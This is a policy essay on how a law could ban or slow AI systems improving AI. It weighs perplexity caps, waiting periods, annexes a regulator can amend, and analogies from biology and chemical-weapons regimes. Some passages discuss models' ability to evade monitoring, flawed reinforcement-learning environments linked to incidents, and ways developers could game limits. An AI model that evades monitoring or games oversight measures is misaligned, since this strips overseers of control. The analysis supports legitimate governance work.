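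An acceleration may also have nothing to do with AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast over the two most recent years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If Anthropic had based its threshold on this score, progress would have come close to twice the old rate when AI wrote very little of the company's code. Enforcing the law would therefore require establishing what caused the acceleration, and nobody can do that by rerunning a year of research without AI.

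A developer could instead test a model's ability to produce gains before using it. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is useful early evidence, but a company that trains frontier models has usually already removed the easy inefficiencies from its own training code, as the 1% gain at Google suggests.

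Khan finds no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop one later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists". She compares it to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled what counted as a reportable incident. Her point applies even more to a ban, because a company that can't measure its gain can't know whether it is breaking the law.

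Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They classify activities by type instead of measuring the gain, and would rather count a harmless activity than miss a harmful one. They treat activities that use little computation as negligible, which would exempt much small-scale tuning. Their approach suits a limit on computing power, since a wrongly classified project only uses up part of the allowance. It suits a criminal ban much less well, and it could miss a search that uses little computation but finds a very valuable algorithm.

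### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure that laboratories already record, perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one third has a perplexity of 3. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

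Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity would suit a drafter because it is a number developers can calculate before release, and because better algorithms lower it just as more chips do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers it a better basis for pacing than computation for the second reason. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of those models.

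A perplexity limit caps one kind of capability, whether humans or AI produced it, so it doesn't measure recursive gain. Human researchers alone may improve a model enough to cross the limit, and a loop in which AI improves a later stage of training may leave the model's perplexity unchanged.

On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures and described three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity doesn't capture what happens in reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

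Kaplan also thinks companies could easily get around the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot this at once, but subtler changes are harder to judge, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time instead of one.

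The third drawback is that a limit meant to make AI safer would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this stage of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' capability did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the leading companies may differ, especially if a cap pushed them to concentrate on the later stages.

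Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that capability could jump quickly if someone stole these algorithms or a company broke the agreement. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too, which again requires deciding which research counts. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the most dangerous recursive gain could happen entirely under the cap.

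凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is recursive gain itself, so his proposal requires the measurement that Khan finds missing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

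### Delaying the return

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that requires no measurement of gain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that this delay could grow. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

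In the growth model's example that reaches infinity after 132 months, a company completes 25 generations in the first ten years. Adding a 14-day wait to each generation reduces that to 19, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 11. More importantly, any such wait keeps the series from reaching infinity, because no generation can take less time than the wait.

These figures assume that all work stops during the wait. But the company could keep working with its previous model, which may be only slightly worse, and the delay would then affect it much less. The rule also needs a definition of "frontier model", and a company might release many small updates and argue that none of them is new.

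For ordinary tuning, though, a waiting period works well. A conventional tuner isn't a frontier model, so an engineer can use it on the first day. An inspector would check when training ended and when the model was first used to work on its successor, and the company's records should show both dates. If an engineer is too cautious and wrongly decides that something counts as improving future AI, the work is delayed by only a few weeks. However, a waiting period is a much weaker rule than a ban, and Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether.

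### Research banned for its expected result

US biologists have worked for years under rules that depend on what an experiment may produce. In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a virus might start a pandemic. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy for the research it funds.

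The 2012 policy covered research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes plague. Agencies had to review a project on one of these if it could reasonably be expected to have any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible, harder to detect or resistant to treatment. They then judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. The list of agents and toxins took a researcher a minute to check and kept most biologists out of the process.

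A list of names misses any agent that isn't on it, and this one contained no coronavirus. The government paused funding in 2014 for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and replaced the pause in 2017 with a review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. A new policy in May 2024 combined the two approaches. For one category of research, it used a longer list of agents and nine experimental outcomes. For the more dangerous category, it used a functional definition covering pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate or severe disease, which could include a virus that nobody had yet discovered.

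The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. His order covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, much like those from 2012. But it applies to any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, not just those on a list, so many more biologists had to work out whether it affected them.

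The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told scientists to review their own projects by the end of June. It then suspended dozens of studies. According to press accounts, these included tuberculosis research that NIH staff had not considered dangerous but the agency's leaders added to the list. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement policy. During those months, whether a project could continue depended largely on how officials read a broad definition.

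The choice of verb would matter even more for AI. Under the 2012 policy, reviewers considered what an experiment could reasonably be expected to do, regardless of the scientist's intent. The words "seek or achieve" cover both intended and accidental results. Few biologists try to make pathogens more transmissible, so a rule against seeking that outcome affects few of them. Nearly all AI researchers seek to make models better, and people who use those models for research then have a better tool for improving AI. A ban on seeking recursive gain would therefore cover most of the field unless it specified how large the gain had to be. A ban on achieving it would punish engineers for gains they didn't expect.

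That leaves the expected size of the gain, which engineers can sometimes predict. They try a method on small models before using it on a large one, and Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They have less evidence for predicting the gain from a new kind of research agent. Biologists also have the advantage that reviewers see a proposal before the experiment begins, and that the usual penalty is losing federal money. The 2025 order allows a ban of up to five years on federal life-science grants. Such a ban would have little effect on a company that pays for its own research, so a law on AI would need a licence that can be withdrawn or a fine large enough to deter violations.

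A regulator could still copy the advance review. Before a large project, the developer would file a forecast of how much the project should speed up work on the next model, along with the small-scale results that support the forecast. Projects above the threshold would need permission, and the regulator would later compare the forecasts with what happened. If one project was forecast to save 3% and saved 15%, the error could be an honest mistake. If a company underestimates its gains ten times in a row, the regulator has good reason to stop accepting its forecasts.

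## A general ban with lists that a regulator can change

A regulator that reviews projects in advance soon collects answers to hard cases, and a legislature could let it write those answers into the law. In this combined form, the statute contains a general ban with a functional definition, and an annex gives examples of permitted and forbidden conduct. A named body can change the annex without a new statute. The following clause is an illustration and comes from no bill:

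> No developer shall let an AI system decide how to change the design, data or training method of a frontier model. Annex A gives examples of permitted conduct, and Annex B of forbidden conduct. The Agency may amend either annex to serve the purpose in section 1. If neither annex resolves a case, the first sentence applies.

Annex A might include "choosing a number from a range that an employee has written down", which most engineers would recognise as tuning. Annex B might include "choosing among training programs that an AI system wrote", which would cover the RECIPE trick, whatever the company called it. If a technique were on neither list, a court would apply the general ban to it, whereas under a closed exemption list it would automatically be illegal.

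The examples need a clear legal status. In the US a regulation can't override a statute, so a court might find that something listed in Annex A violates the ban. An engineer who had relied on the annex would probably still avoid conviction, because US courts generally don't let the government punish people for reasonably trusting an official assurance that their conduct was lawful. The legislature could remove the doubt by making Annex A a complete defence, though a careless entry would then do more damage.

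### How the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), combines a general ban with lists of chemicals. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it was made. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

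A water company can therefore store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect its supply, while an army that fills shells with the same chlorine has made a chemical weapon. The amount must also fit the purpose, so testing an antidote can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent but not 500 kilograms. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the popular idea of a chemical weapon, a toxic chemical in a bomb or shell, covers only a small part of what the treaty bans.

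The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals that anyone is known to have developed or used as weapons, along with the main ingredients for the last stage of making them. The ban also applies to chemicals that aren't on any schedule, such as chlorine.

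A ban this general can cover conduct that nobody had in mind. US prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a doorknob, a car door and a mailbox to hurt her husband's lover. The victim burned her thumb, and Bond was sentenced to six years in prison. The law covered her conduct if read literally, but in Bond v. United States (2014) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an ordinary local assault without a clearer sign that Congress intended it to. An annex of permitted or excluded conduct can settle such cases earlier, but only if the regulator anticipates them.

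Like a ban on seeking recursive gain, the general purpose criterion itself would work badly for AI because nearly all AI researchers want better models. The words about types and quantities are more useful. If a company says it is only tuning a learning rate, but gives its software 10,000 chips for a month and permission to rewrite the training code, its preparations don't match its stated purpose.

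### The 20 months it took to list Novichok

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In June, the same poison caused a death in nearby Amesbury.

The agent wasn't on any schedule, but it was already illegal as a weapon because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. The schedules affected oversight. According to Costanzi Research, a website on chemical weapons, listing the agents brought them under the treaty's rules on declaration and verification, which are especially strict for Schedule 1. Until then, a laboratory that made a Novichok for research didn't have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

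*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces how the convention's members changed its list of chemicals for the first time since 1997.

| Step | Date | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The US, Canada and the Netherlands formally propose adding two families of chemicals | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| The treaty's Executive Council recommends the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 316 |
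| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 401 |
| The conference of member states approves the change | 27 November 2019 | 633 |
| The change takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 826 |

The formal process took 600 days, even by the fast route for technical changes. Under that route, the council's recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days. Russia objected after 85 days, which sent the proposal to the next full conference. Approved changes take effect 180 days after members receive formal notice. Without the objection, the new list could have applied from about October 2019, eight months earlier. Russia changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

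The states also disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. The joint proposal described each family as a molecular skeleton with four places where a chemist can attach groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle puts the number of possible molecules at about 300 billion, not counting those with ring-shaped groups. Russia's versions of the two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each place and covered seven molecules. Critics objected that the broad entries probably included chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might not be enough.

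The treaty limits what its members may add. According to OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), members must consider whether someone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's aims. OPCW's head found that one of Russia's five proposals, a group of 14 chemicals, didn't meet the criteria, and Russia eventually withdrew it. An AI law could limit its regulator similarly, for example by allowing it to add a technique to Annex B only if the technique lets software make a decision that people used to make.

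The new list was soon incomplete. In August 2020, about ten weeks after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories identified a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule, though the general ban still covered it. Kelle concludes that lists have inherent limits as a way to implement a general ban, and recommends that the members reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

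Secrecy had also delayed updates to the schedules. The treaty's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but found no verifiable information. Later, some governments worried that publishing details would help others make the agents. Annex B would have the same problem. The regulator may not hear of a powerful new training method until long after a laboratory starts using it, and if the regulator then listed the method as forbidden, every other laboratory would learn that it works.

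### What the MIRI draft would restrict

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that borrows from the chemical weapons regime. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines fixed limits on computation with a functional ban on certain research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of what governments could agree to.

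The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³. A developer that plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must first hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone with more than sixteen of these chips must keep them in a monitored facility.

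These limits would soon weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 81 times as many operations today. They therefore also restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. The text gives four examples: much better or much cheaper methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

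Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system does the research. Li's agents could go on designing collision detectors without supervision, but a human mathematician who found a far cheaper way to train language models might break the rules, even working only on paper. The draft is too broad for a state that wants to stop only AI improving AI, but it avoids most arguments about whether a person or an AI system really made a decision.

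The draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", but the draft doesn't define "large-scale". If an engineer tests 200 settings on a general-purpose model and each test takes 10²⁰ operations, each test is far below the threshold for approval. Together the tests use 2 × 10²² operations, so the search needs approval if it counts as one run. A student's search over twenty learning rates on a small model would be far below the threshold even if its tests were counted together.

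AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, equivalent to about three days of progress at the rate the draft cites. That is not a dramatic reduction, so the kernel work would probably be legal. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future AI chip, which would probably be illegal because the example about chip design sets no minimum gain.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model but doesn't change the model's weights, so its search isn't a training run. The commentary on the draft calls for a ban on better algorithms for running models as well as for training them, but the example in the treaty text mentions only training. To ban the system, a regulator would have to rely on the treaty's general wording about advancing towards superintelligence.

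### A list of what may go into a model

The draft also contains an unusual exemption list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Any run above 10²² operations may use only the techniques on it. Inspectors compare the training code with the list, and don't need to establish how the developer came up with the code. If an AI agent spends a month on small models and discovers a new optimiser, the developer can't use it in a run above the threshold until the regulator lists it.

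An inspector can't tell from a program whether a person or a model wrote it, which made ControlAI's idea of found systems unworkable. The whitelist avoids this problem because it makes an unfamiliar method suspicious whoever wrote it, and Scher and colleagues would treat such a method as evidence of restricted research. But an agent could still find better settings for a listed technique, or better training data if the list permits the way the agent produced it. The list also needs careful wording, because an entry that read "hyperparameter optimisation" would bring back the arguments about what that term covers.

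### Who can change the MIRI draft, and how fast

A Coalition Technical Body would maintain the list and define restricted research in more detail. One of its divisions would classify that research as either banned or controlled. Controlled research would stay legal but be monitored. Researchers could ask this division whether a project was restricted. The technical body would answer to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the US and China. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

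The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The Novichok amendment took 20 times as long as this 30-day period. The full membership would also hold a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

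The draft sets out a clear emergency process for changing the definitions of restricted research, but the ordinary process is unclear. The article that gives the technical body its ordinary power to propose changes lists six other articles but omits the one on restricted research. Yet the restricted research article says that changes to its definitions must follow that ordinary process. Negotiators could easily fix this, but it shows that the power to amend a definition needs to be drafted as carefully as the definition itself.

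The draft is also out of date in a way that changing its lists would not fix. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable of substantially advancing superintelligence by doing research, so they focused on training. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Inspectors would now need to know what existing models were working on, which the draft describes as much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new one. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

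### Changing a number and changing the measure

An amending power helps little if it covers the wrong part of the definition. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

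California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, could have had the same trouble. From 2027, an agency could have changed the amount of computation that brought a model under the law, but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. If training had become much cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen below that figure and outside the law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds for general-purpose models, while California's later law, SB 53, requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

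For AI improving AI, the number might be how many experiments an agent may choose before a person must approve the next one, and the measure would be experiments chosen by the agent. If agents stopped running separate experiments and instead adjusted a model continuously, an agency that could change only the number would have no way to adapt the rule.

In their comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect any law without it to drift from its target by default, in one direction or both. They also take seriously the three main worries about updating: companies won't be able to plan, an agency will extend its powers too far, and it will lack expertise. Most of their advice is about limiting an agency's choices without removing them.

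A purpose clause is their main protection against overreach. In one of their examples, a regulator must exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk" to public health and safety. Such a statement can affect how a court reads a law. Recital 17 of the EU's gene directive allowed the Court of Justice to narrow the word "mutagenesis". For a ban on AI improving AI, the clause might read: "The purpose of this Act is to keep people in charge of which changes go into frontier models." The regulator could then list a language-model tuner that works within a written range, but it would struggle to justify listing an agent that rewrites the training code.

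### Reviews, expiry dates and advance answers

Periodic reviews make changes more predictable. Arnold and Bernardo recommend that reviews have a fixed frequency, a set procedure, and advance notice of the evidence the regulator will consider. They also recommend that the regulator be able to act between reviews when necessary. A company might then know, for example, that the annexes change every January and that it will see proposals in September.

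A sunset date goes further, because a provision expires unless someone renews it. The US ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004. A sunset date on the whole ban would favour its opponents, who would only have to prevent a vote. A date on each entry in Annex A would favour its supporters, because exemptions would lapse by default. If every exemption lasted two years, "hyperparameter optimisation", listed in 2022, would have come up for renewal in 2024 and 2026. By 2026 language models were doing the tuning, and the regulator could have renewed the entry for conventional tuners only. But if it was short of staff and missed the deadline, thousands of engineers would have risked prosecution overnight. An expired entry should therefore stay in force until the regulator decides, perhaps for up to six months.

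Advance rulings suit cases that the lists don't settle. An engineer describes her project, and the regulator tells her whether it is legal before she starts. The ruling should bind the regulator as long as her description was accurate. If companies submit 5,000 questions a year and each takes 20 hours, the regulator needs about 60 full-time specialists to answer them. Publishing the answers without company names would reduce the number of questions, because many engineers would have the same one. The most common answers could later become entries in the annexes.

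A provisional safe harbour protects people while they wait for the regulator to decide. Arnold and Bernardo describe exemptions that can be temporary or permanent, and can apply by default or require evidence first. A developer might notify the regulator of a new kind of tuner and use it legally after 30 days unless the regulator objected. If the regulator objected later, the developer would have to stop but would face no penalty for its earlier use. This works well when mistakes are reversible, but supporters of a ban fear an irreversible one. They would probably want the default to depend on scale, with automatic protection for small models and explicit permission required for frontier models.

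Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country. Any substance not on the list counts as new and needs clearance before manufacture. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that a definition of frontier AI could similarly distinguish models that regulators understand from those they don't. A ban that treated techniques this way would exempt random search from the first day, and a new research agent only after regulators had studied it. But familiarity, like a record of safe use, is weaker evidence of safety for an AI technique than for a chemical.

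### When an agency interprets "autonomously"

In the US, courts have recently made it harder for agencies to update a vague law by interpretation. Suppose Congress wrote a ban using the phrase "autonomously facilitate or conduct" from the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, left "autonomously" undefined, and told an agency to enforce the ban. The agency issues a rule under which software acts autonomously if it chooses more than ten experiments in a row without approval. A company whose agents choose 50 in a row sues. It argues that "autonomously" means with no human involvement at all, and that its scientists check the results every morning.

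Until 2024 the agency would have had a good chance. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide which reading is better, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything from 1 to 3 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would choose the interpretation more faithful to the statute, and the manufacturers might win.

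The end of deference matters even more for later updates. Under Chevron, an agency could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another as technology changed. The majority in Loper Bright held that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it. If a court decided that "autonomously" meant more than ten unapproved experiments, the agency couldn't lower the limit to five by reinterpreting the word. Chevron would have been less help with a criminal ban anyway, because the Supreme Court said in 2014 that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws.

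Congress can avoid most of this by stating that the agency "shall define 'autonomously' by regulation and update the definition at least once a year". Loper Bright leaves such explicit powers in place. But if Congress authorised only a limit on the number of experiments, a court might not let the agency switch to a limit on computation. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and whether to allow automated AI research could be one. The Institute for Law & AI raises the same risk for an agency's definition of frontier AI.

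Congress must also give the agency some guiding principle, though courts have rarely found one too vague. The Supreme Court kept this lenient test in 2025. An agency's power to change a list can extend to crimes. In Touby v. United States (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances to avoid an imminent danger to the public. People who then made the drug could go to prison. The statute set out what he had to consider first, and an AI law would need similar limits.

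Even with explicit power to change the lists, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final version, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of AI chips to China. Congress could also set shorter deadlines in the ban.

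### Letting the ranking do the updating

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a rule in June 2026 that would need no amendments (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. When another laboratory took the lead, the restriction would pass to it automatically. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by restricting itself.

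Ordinary tuning would stay legal, as it would under Amodei's waiting period. The rule would also limit the leading company's advantage, and Howard considers that limit critical. But the frontier could still advance, although Howard claims that it can't "by definition". The second-ranked laboratory could use the best model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop, and the first laboratory could use the new model to overtake it. If each new leader was 5% better than the last, the frontier would be 63% higher after ten changes. The leader could also keep working with its own previous model, or with people alone.

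If the proposal became law, someone would have to decide which model was best. The difference between scores of 80 and 79 may be due to chance, and one model can lead in mathematics while another leads in coding. A company could avoid the restriction by keeping its strongest model out of the ranking and using it internally, so an inspector would have to test unreleased models too. An engineer could also start breaking the law overnight because a competitor had withdrawn a model. Publishing the ranking every three months, with a month's notice before it took effect, would solve that problem. The phrase "working on frontier AI" would still need a definition, and perhaps its own annex, because Howard's rule updates only the list of people it restricts, not the description of what they may not do.

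### Capture, delay and who really decides

The combined form gives a regulator a lot of power over a few very rich companies, which will try to influence the regulator and employ most of the people who understand the techniques. A large laboratory might propose adding "supervised agentic optimisation" to Annex A and send ten specialists to explain why it is harmless. A university group or a campaign for a stricter ban has no specialists to send. Fixed criteria and published reasons would help, as would a rule that any outsider may propose removing an entry. In the MIRI draft, the more likely problem is a government protecting its own laboratories. If the US or China refused to extend an emergency restriction, the old rule would return after 30 days.

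The harm from a delay depends on which annex is out of date. The general ban may still cover a dangerous new method that is missing from Annex B, just as the chemical weapons ban covered Novichok. But if a harmless method is missing from Annex A, careful engineers may avoid it until the agency acts, which could take years. The regulator should therefore have a faster procedure for adding harmless techniques than chemical weapons inspectors had for adding poisons, at least where the models are small.

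Frequent changes also cause problems. If the regulator forbids a technique 40 days into a 90-day training run that uses it, and the restriction lapses on day 70, the company loses a month and pays for thousands of idle chips. Exempting runs already under way would prevent this, but companies would then rush to start long runs before every review. A reasonable compromise is to let existing runs finish unless the regulator identifies a specific danger, in which case it must publish its reasons.

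A deeper objection is that the legislature may only appear to have made a decision. One way to check is to remove the annexes and see whether the ban still means anything. Without its schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid an army to fill shells with chlorine. The MIRI draft's limits on computation would also survive, but its research ban is less secure because the text gives no criteria for separating controlled research from banned research. A scientist could not tell from the treaty whether her work was monitored or banned, so the division that answered her would in effect be making the law.

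The illustrative clause is better, but its meaning depends mostly on the word "decide". If the agency could list as permitted an agent that proposes 2,000 changes a day for a person to approve in bulk, it could reverse the ban without amending the statute. The legislature should therefore settle that case in the main text and let the agency determine how many changes a person can properly review in a day.

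## The same clauses applied to techniques from 2012 to 2026

A regulator needs the power to amend a definition only if the definition goes wrong over time. The five wordings discussed so far all do, in different ways. To compare them, suppose a legislature passed each one in a simple form and never changed a word:

- The exemption list bans AI improving AI, except by hyperparameter optimisation, neural architecture search and data augmentation.
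- The found-systems rule, from *A Narrow Path*, bans using one found system to give considerable help in building another.
- The autonomy test, from ControlAI's UK draft, bans AI research in which an AI system determines the designs or methods and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.
- The openness test bans automated searches whose candidates are programs.
- The recursive gain test bans using an AI system to shorten the development of the next frontier model by more than 10%.

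### Five techniques and the verdicts on them

The oldest technique in the comparison is random hyperparameter search, which James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio defended in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012). Many engineers then tried settings on a regular grid. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine, which helps when the learning rate matters much more than the other setting. If 5% of the possible combinations are good enough, the chance that 60 random trials miss them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, however many settings the engineer is tuning.

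The other four have already appeared: Zoph and Le's learned architecture search (posted in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017), AutoML-Zero's evolved learning algorithms (2020), AlphaEvolve's use of language models to evolve programs (2025), and the research agents of 2026.

Suppose the drafter wants to stop the feedback loop without restricting older research. She wants to allow the first three techniques and ban the last two when a company uses them on frontier models. Banning AlphaEvolve is debatable, because its new kernel saved only 1% of Gemini's training time, but she would rather stop the method before it finds something bigger. An asterisk in the table marks where a clause gives an answer she doesn't want or no clear answer.

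| Technique | Exemption list | Found systems | Autonomy | Openness of search | Recursive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hyperparameter search (2012) | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Learned architecture search (2017) | Legal | Banned* | Unclear* | Legal | Legal |
| Evolved learning algorithms (2020) | Probably banned* | Search legal, use of the result banned* | Probably banned* | Banned* | Legal |
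| Language-model evolution of algorithms (2025) | Banned | Unclear* | Unclear* | Banned | Legal* |
| Agents that run AI research (2026) | Arguably legal* | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear* |

All five wordings handle random search correctly, so that example alone would have given a drafter no reason to prefer one over another.

### Where the verdicts go wrong

The found-systems rule is the first to fail, because it would have banned Zoph and Le's experiment on tiny photographs. Their controller was a trained network, as were the classifiers it designed, and choosing a classifier's whole architecture is hard to describe as minor help. The autonomy test gives no clear answer about the same experiment. Zoph and Le specified the options the controller could choose from, but nobody specified the winning design. The UK draft doesn't settle whether specifying the options counts as specifying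 every design that can be built from them. If it does, the search was legal. If it doesn't, a prosecutor could also argue that nobody specified the learning rate a tuner picks from a range.

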